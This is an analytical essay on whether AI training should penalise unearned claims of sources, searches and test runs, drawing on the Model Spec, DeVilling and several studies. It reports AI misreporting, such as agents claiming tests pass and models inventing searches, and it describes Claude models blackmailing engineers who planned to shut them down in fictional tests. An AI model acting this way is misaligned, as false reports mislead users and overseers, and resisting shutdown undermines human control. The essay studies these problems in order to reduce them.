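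## Whether training should penalise unearned claims

Users may be no better off if a model stops writing "I'm certain" but gives the same wrong answers. Penalising false claims about a source, check or licence achieves more, because the claims removed are themselves false statements. In the Nouakchott example, the model named the right capital but claimed a search it never ran, which gave the user a false account of where the answer came from.

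The false account can do harm even when the answer is right. A lawyer who copies an invented case into a court filing can face sanctions even if the legal point is sound. False reports also discourage people from checking. Suppose an agent's code is faulty in 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the project's tests would catch 80 of those faults. A programmer who runs the tests every time releases 20 faulty programs. If the agent writes the same code but claims every time that all tests pass, a programmer who believes it and skips the tests releases all 100.

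### Indifference to truth

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes a broader case, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*. For Frankfurt, liars must have some belief about what is true to hide it, while bullshitters care only how their statements come across, not whether they are true. DeVilling argues that RLHF produces bullshit in this sense, because raters favour answers that seem helpful, complete and polished, whether or not the model has any basis for them. In one example, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and the model answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time access, the model apologised and said it couldn't know the time.

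Frankfurt was describing people, however. Indifference is an attitude, and a model may have no attitudes. DeVilling accepts that models lack beliefs and intentions, and locates the indifference in the process that produces the text. DeVilling calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter", and defines a statement as bullshit if its confidence depends on the impression it makes rather than the evidence for it.

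That answer is enough to decide on a penalty, since a trainer can change what training rewards without settling whether models have beliefs. Frankfurt's bullshitter is at fault for not caring about the truth, but here any blame belongs to the developers who chose the reward formula, because a formula can't be at fault.

DeVilling also overstates the case against training by describing RLHF as a system in which truth "carries no gradient", meaning that greater accuracy earns no extra reward. Accuracy earns some reward because raters notice some errors and developers also train models on problems whose answers software can verify. The description is more accurate for reliability phrases than for answers. If a reward model receives only the text, the reward does not depend on whether "I ran the tests" is true.

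DeVilling proposes that confidence should be proportional to evidence, and expresses this as a ratio:

Φ = expected confidence of the wording ÷ expected support from evidence

A value near 1 means that the expressed confidence matches the evidence, a much higher one means overclaiming, and a much lower one means needless doubt. If the wording expresses a confidence of 0.9 and the evidence supports 0.6, Φ is 1.5. The ratio would be a poor training target as it stands because, if the averages cover many answers, a model could overclaim on half of them, underclaim on the rest and still score 1. DeVilling offers the ratio as a guiding principle, acknowledges that evidential support is hard to measure, and presents the paper as a conceptual argument without new data.

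### Plain statements and unnecessary hedges

Users rely on plain statements almost as much as on certainty phrases, so penalising only words such as "certain" will achieve little. DeVilling distinguishes calibration from humility with the example of a model that has 70% confidence in its answers to 50 questions and gets 35 of them right. Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", users can't see its doubt.

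OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks answers partly by how confidently they are worded. From best to worst, the order is a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, declining to answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

A plain statement can count as confident even without a certainty phrase. One example in the Spec concerns the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a code that a program can calculate but a model is unlikely to have memorised. Giving a wrong code after "I believe it's" is a violation, and giving the same code with no qualification is a worse one. In another example, stating that 127 species of large animals died out in the last ice age is a violation, while "over 100" is acceptable.

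The opposite risk is that a penalty makes models hedge answers that are right, and users then reject them. How much a model should hedge depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, which the ranking doesn't specify. Suppose a trainer assigns these values:

| Outcome | Ordinary question | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
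| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 | −1 |
| Confident wrong answer | −2 | −10 |

If an answer to an ordinary question has probability p of being right, stating it confidently scores p − 2(1 − p) on average, and hedging it scores 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p). The model therefore scores best by declining when p is below about 38%, hedging between 38% and 88%, and answering confidently above that. For the drug dose, it scores best by hedging between about 56% and 98%.

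These values are invented, but the Spec's rule of thumb follows the same logic. A model should express doubt when doing so would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when it is less sure or an error would do more harm. A penalty therefore needn't make the model hedge everything, if the trainer also takes into account the harm of hedging correct answers.

Neither problem is as serious for false claims of fact. A model can leave out an invented source without adding a hedge. The user may trust the answer just as much, but no longer has a false reason not to check it.

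### Mistaken graders

Any automatic grader will punish some true claims. If 20 of 100 claims are unfaithful, roughly the rate in Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents, a grader as accurate as GPT-6 Astra was in that study catches about 17 of them and wrongly flags about 2 of the other 80. By the deterrence formula in the previous section, deterring unfaithful use of a phrase that gains 0.1 in reward takes a penalty above 0.115, while true claims still raise expected reward until the penalty reaches about 4.6. Because that range is wide, occasional mistakes aren't a good reason to avoid penalties for claims that can be checked against a log.

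Many claims are harder to settle. Chen and colleagues could confirm or refute fewer than 1% of agents' statements that their work had passed verification. A grader that treated every unconfirmed statement as false would have punished nearly all of them, including any that were true. A trainer can avoid this by penalising only claims that the evidence contradicts, but vague claims then escape the penalty.

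Graders can also disagree about what a phrase means. DeVilling describes a chatbot that writes "Based on typical shipping times, your package should arrive within 3-5 business days" and calls the answer fabricated because the model can't see any shipping data. But typical delivery times are general knowledge, and the answer doesn't mention tracking the package. A grader that shared DeVilling's reading would penalise an answer that many users would consider honest.

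### Implied authority

A penalty for explicit claims of having checked something would miss wording that only implies a check. A model that loses reward for writing "I ran the tests" might instead write "This handles every date format correctly", which sounds like the result of a test. The model in the Tokyo example didn't claim to have looked at a clock, but such an exact time implied that it had access to one.

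A rule against misleading omissions would catch more than a penalty on unearned claims. The Spec's section "Do not lie" also covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A grader can apply part of this rule without judging tone. It can check the log for facts the user needs, such as a failed search or the fact that no test was run, and see whether the model's report mentions them. Training could then reward a model for saying "I haven't run this code" rather than leaving that out.

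Penalising unearned explicit claims wouldn't stop a chatbot from writing like a doctor. But an unsure user can ask "Did you run it?" or "Are you a doctor?", and a trainer can penalise a false answer to either question because it is an explicit claim.

### Narrow penalties

A penalty may also correct only the kinds of claim it covers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with a different problem at Anthropic, where some Claude models had behaved badly in tests using fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers who planned to shut them down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the tests, but misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also discussed ethics and values.

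However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked better. Three million tokens (pieces of words) of this material matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best in an audit of overall misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere. They still consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as a weakness to one trick for getting round a model's safeguards.

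It isn't clear whether false claims of having checked something are a narrow problem. If a model writes "all tests pass" mainly because programmers' reports often end that way, a direct penalty may be enough. If the phrase is part of a wider tendency to misreport, the penalty may stop the model from inventing test results but not from claiming to have read documents it never opened. A trainer could find out by penalising only false test reports and then measuring false claims about reading.

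The comparison is indirect because the study concerned blackmail and sabotage, and most of its experiments used example answers instead of penalties. Still, the study gives trainers a reason to combine a penalty with examples in which an assistant explains why it reports its work accurately.

### User preferences and the cost of candour

A company might decide against penalising unearned claims in training because its customers prefer confident products, as players did in one of the trivia games. Feedback on real products seems more mixed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", and reflected user feedback on tone and conversational flow.

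A chatbot may lose less trust by correcting its own mistake than by having someone else correct it. In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later, from Drew itself, an expert chatbot called Dr Kerry, or a webpage. Participants then rated Drew on seven-point scales.

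| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections worked about equally well, but Drew was more credible after correcting itself than after a correction from elsewhere. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. Their design can't establish that, because they measured credibility only at the end, and in every group Drew made an error that was corrected. The experiment also covered only one error in one session.

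Some participants read more into the correction than it justified. One took it to mean that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", although the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. Admitting an error can therefore give users an unearned impression that a system checks its claims.

Drew's admission came after an error, so the experiment doesn't show how users would respond to "I haven't tested this" in a first answer. They might well prefer "all tests pass", but that would be because they believe it, so their preference is a poor reason to reward a model for saying it falsely.

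### Alternatives to a penalty

A trainer could reward earned claims instead of penalising unearned ones. Suppose "I ran the tests" adds 0.1 to the reward, running them subtracts 0.05 because training discourages long runs, and the trainer adds 0.2 when the log confirms the claim. A true claim then gets 0.25, a false one gets 0.1 and silence gets nothing. A model that can run the tests gets the most reward by running them and saying so. If the tests are missing or broken, however, a false claim still gets more than silence, so the trainer would also need a penalty for false claims or a reward for admitting the problem. The bonus could also encourage trivial checks, like the 19-millisecond plugin test described earlier.

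Another option is to show users the evidence, as Al Hasan and Biswas recommend for coding tools. Since 2 October 2026, an OpenAI public beta has let developers retrieve the messages and tool calls from a single turn of an agent's work. A coding tool could use such a record to show the test command and its result beside "all tests pass", and a search engine could show the passage that supports a sentence. Reading this would take less effort than opening a link, which most participants in the earlier experiments didn't do. But many people can't judge a test log, and a log can't show that the test was adequate.

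Software could also check each claim before the user sees it and remove those that fail. If an answer set had 100 claims, 20 of them unfaithful, a grader as accurate as the one in Yang and colleagues' study would leave about 81 claims, 3 of them unfaithful. The check takes extra time and computing for every answer, and it removes a few true claims.

Checking before display has two advantages over a penalty, provided the results stay out of training. Training doesn't push the model towards vaguer wording that the software can't check. The grader also remains an independent test of how often the model makes false claims, which it wouldn't be if it supplied the training reward. A developer could combine the two methods by using one grader in training and another for display and measurement.

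None of these alternatives does much for "I'm certain", which no log can confirm.

### Developers' written rules

The 2025 *Model Spec* gives its rules different levels of authority. "Do not lie" applies unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise. It requires models to be forthright about their knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions. Models should also explain the side effects of their actions and provide a more detailed audit trail on request. "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, so context can override it without an explicit instruction. By default, models should express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only when asked.

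The Spec also permits some false claims. In one example, a user writing a satirical article asks for invented government statistics, and the model gives an unemployment rate prefaced with "According to the Ministry of Finance". OpenAI doesn't consider this lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. A penalty for false sourcing phrases would need the same exception.

Another example is harder to defend. A company instructs a chatbot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks whether it does, the answer OpenAI approves begins "I'm not sure". This hedge is as unearned as a false "I'm certain", and the user hasn't agreed to be misled. OpenAI adds that misleading people in this way may violate its usage policies, but that leaves enforcement to OpenAI instead of the model.

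In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published that October, announced a version organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

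Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution of behavioural principles. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution in training and aims for models that are "helpful, honest, and harmless". Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that such principles can affect behaviour. They had Claude rewrite each answer in their advice examples to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Models trained on the rewritten examples misbehaved in about 1% of the tests, compared with 19% for models trained on examples made without this step. Those tests didn't measure whether models reported their sources or checks accurately.

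A written rule isn't evidence that a model follows it. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI described the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, not as a claim that its models already follow it.

### Certainty phrases and claims of fact

The 2025 Spec gives models more flexibility in how they express doubt than in whether their reports are true, although the division isn't clean, since "Do not lie" also mentions confidence. There is good reason for training to treat the two differently. When users expect the truth, a model should never invent sources or tests, and it loses nothing useful by avoiding this. But phrases such as "I'm certain" can help users tell a model's surest answers from the rest, so training should penalise too little confidence as well as too much, as a proper scoring rule does.

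"I'm certain" and "I looked this up" also differ in what a trainer can learn from a single answer. DeVilling wants training to penalise overconfident statements even when they turn out to be right. When a model says "I'm certain" and is right, the trainer usually can't tell from that one answer whether the model was overconfident. The Brier score doesn't require the trainer to know, because an overconfident model gains a little when it is right and loses more when it is wrong. DeVilling's demand makes sense for "I looked this up". If the log shows no search, that claim is false and deserves the same penalty whether or not the answer is right.
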